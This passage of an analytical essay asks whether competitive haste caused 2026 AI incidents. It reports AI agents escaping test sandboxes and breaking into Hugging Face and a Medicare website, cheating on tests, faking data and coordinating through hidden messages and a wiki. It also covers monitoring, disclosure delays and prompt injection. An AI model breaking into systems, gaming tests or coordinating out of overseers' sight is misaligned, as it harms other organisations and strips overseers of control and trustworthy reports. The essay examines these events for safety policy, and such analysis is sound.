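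But OpenAI did most of this after a serious accident, and found it expensive. In a December post, it argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and proposed industry-wide safety thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). Competition didn't prevent the pause, but it may well affect how long the next one lasts.

### The Hugging Face breach

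The accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests on isolated computers meant to keep the models off the internet, but the models got out. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

The AI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Many cooperated by leaving each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

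OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes:

- **Training that rewarded cheating.** In an earlier training run, agents had increasingly looked for ways around the rules, and some had earned rewards for it.
- **Tasks with no known solution.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, because the agents rarely gave up.
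- **Missing safeguards.** OpenAI hadn't applied the protections that it uses in its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make this kind of break-in more than 100 times less likely. Its latest monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.
- **Missed warnings.** In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

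Haste could explain some of the entries on the list, though it isn't one of them. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. It restarted the tests within days, before it understood what the agents had been doing. A company in less of a hurry might have waited, but staff who thought they had fixed an ordinary fault would have restarted the tests even without competitive pressure.

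The missing monitoring also has two possible explanations. Monitoring uses computing power that a company could put toward its next model, so competition gives it a reason to monitor less. OpenAI says it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but had misjudged which work that was.

Outside investigators couldn't settle the question. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The decisions that might reveal time pressure came mostly in May, June and the first days of July.

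### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in came to light much later. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get unpublished data from one government body, it broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

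Documents released by the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
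| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had heard about it | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The last nine days of the delay happened mostly inside the Australian government. But OpenAI had already waited at least 29 days after recording the break-in before telling anyone in that government.

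None of the documents shows that a deadline or a rival contributed to the break-in. OpenAI found the incident while looking back through billions of agent runs, so it had been running far more agents than it could watch at the time. Competition is a plausible reason for expanding that fast, but cheap computing and ordinary curiosity would also explain it.

### Is haste to blame for these incidents?

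By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In six cases published in September, all from training or tests, agents had hidden mistakes, made up data or acted without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Four more cases, published in October, involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI discovered and disclosed two of these, which it rated critical, only months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

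The best-documented of these incidents happened inside OpenAI before any release, so these aren't typical examples of rushed deployment. Testing for longer before release would not have prevented a break-in that took place during a test. If haste played a part, it was earlier, when the company started risky experiments before building a safe place to run them.

The underlying fault wasn't new either. METR had seen o3 cheat on its tests 15 months before the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI names cheating as a main cause of that breach. OpenAI knew that its models cheated and had no reliable fix, but it kept making them more capable. This fits the worry that capabilities are outrunning safety research better than it fits the idea that short tests are hiding faults.

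Other developers have had similar accidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests. METR has counted 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. All these companies are competing, so the count can't show how many incidents would have happened without competition.

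METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study the training data. They would also need schedules and internal messages to find out whether haste contributed to the incidents. A message in which a manager refuses a request for two more weeks because of a rival's launch would be much better evidence than anything published so far.

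There is still a simple statistical reason to expect short tests to miss faults. If a fault appears once in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

If a fault occurs about once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, compared with 63% for 10,000 tasks and 95% for 30,000. A company that cuts its testing from 30,000 tasks to 1,000 will therefore probably release the model without seeing the fault. Short tests still reveal common faults, such as o3's cheating.

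### Why early faults are hard to undo

A developer can often fix a fault for every user at once if it runs the service itself, but not if people run the software on their own computers. In March 2026, OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, described an example of each. OpenAI patched a flaw in ChatGPT that could have leaked users' data, which protected all users immediately. Critical flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that users install themselves, exposed more than 170,000 installations to attack, and some users had already lost money. Each owner had to install the fix, and the PHP emergency showed that many owners never do.

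Faults in a basic design last longer still. An AI browser reads web pages and acts for its user, for example by answering emails, so instructions hidden in a page can misdirect it. OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has said AI browsers may always be vulnerable to this attack, called prompt injection. Any company that copies the design also inherits the weakness, and the feature is hard to remove once customers depend on an agent that reads their email.

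AI-written code can spread faults in the same way. In 2025 Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution. The models' code contained a security flaw 45% of the time, and newer and larger models did little better. Veracode has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tools for finding such flaws. The models of late 2026 may write safer code, but most of the AI-written patches that Mierczuk and colleagues tested in 2026 were unsafe.

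Neither study measured how much of this code reaches users. Code review can catch many of the flaws, but a team in a hurry may accept any code that runs. If other programs come to rely on the flawed part, fixing it later may break them, which is why the PHP developers took so long.

A software patch can't restore lost trust, and safety work depends on the cooperation of governments, outside researchers and rival companies. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about OpenAI's delay. The government set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over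 the Hugging Face incident.

The anger in both countries may lead to useful rules, but it will also make officials slower to believe the company's next reassurance, especially after another discovery. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who found this concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably known about it. The company apparently decided not to disclose it.

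Hugging Face reacted quite differently. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and by the next day it had told both Hugging Face and the public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. The Hugging Face breach was the more serious of the two, so the damage to trust seems to depend heavily on how soon the company admits responsibility.

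Broken promises do similar damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Anthropic may have been right that the old promise was unworkable, and saying so was more honest than quietly ignoring the promise. But a coordinated pause would require companies to trust one another's promises to stop, which is harder after one of them has withdrawn a promise before it was tested.

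### The case for early release

Like long tests, real use exposes rare faults because it involves many tasks. If people give a new model a million tasks a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks will appear about 100 times on the first day, even if laboratory tests missed it. Users also try things that no tester would think of.

A gradual release gets most of this benefit with far fewer failures. If the company starts with 1% of users, the model does 10,000 tasks a day and the fault appears about once a day. There is a 95% chance that it will appear within three days, and it will cause about three failures in that time, compared with 300 in a full release. But this works only if somebody notices the fault. If the company took 54 days to spot it, as OpenAI may have done with Medicare, even the small release would cause about 54 failures. A gradual release also doesn't work for a fault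 that does irreparable harm the first time.

Early release also gives society time to adapt. After the Hugging Face incident, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026) said that seeing such a failure now gives governments, companies and researchers a chance to prepare. People who have dealt with a clumsy AI agent may be better prepared for a skilful one. Early release also benefits defenders. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues that a few American companies won't be able to keep advanced hacking abilities to themselves for long, so trusted defenders throughout society should have the tools. Delangue likewise wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

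The 2026 incidents are also an unexpected argument for release. OpenAI's public products had stronger safeguards than its internal tests, so keeping a model inside the company didn't make it safe. Secrecy also let faults go unreported for months, whereas customers would probably have complained. This doesn't justify releasing a model before testing it, but a delay helps only if the company uses the time to make the model and its surroundings safer.

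### How to tell early release from haste

What a company did before a release and what it could still do afterwards are a better guide to whether the release was hasty than its date. In a useful early release, the company first looks for faults that could do severe harm, then starts with few users to learn about the rest. It monitors what the model does, and someone has the authority to stop it. The company can also withdraw the model, which rules out releasing the weights while the model's worst faults are unknown.

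OpenAI adopted some of these practices after the Hugging Face breach. When its monitors raise their most serious kind of alarm, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for its results. It describes full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, as a goal.

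Such documents would help outsiders recognise haste if companies wrote them before the release decision and let independent reviewers read them. Reviewers could see which test results would have delayed the release, and whether the company did delay when it got such a result. They could also compare the planned release date with the actual one. If a company brings a release forward in the week after a rival's launch, with no new evidence that the model is safe, competition is the most likely explanation.
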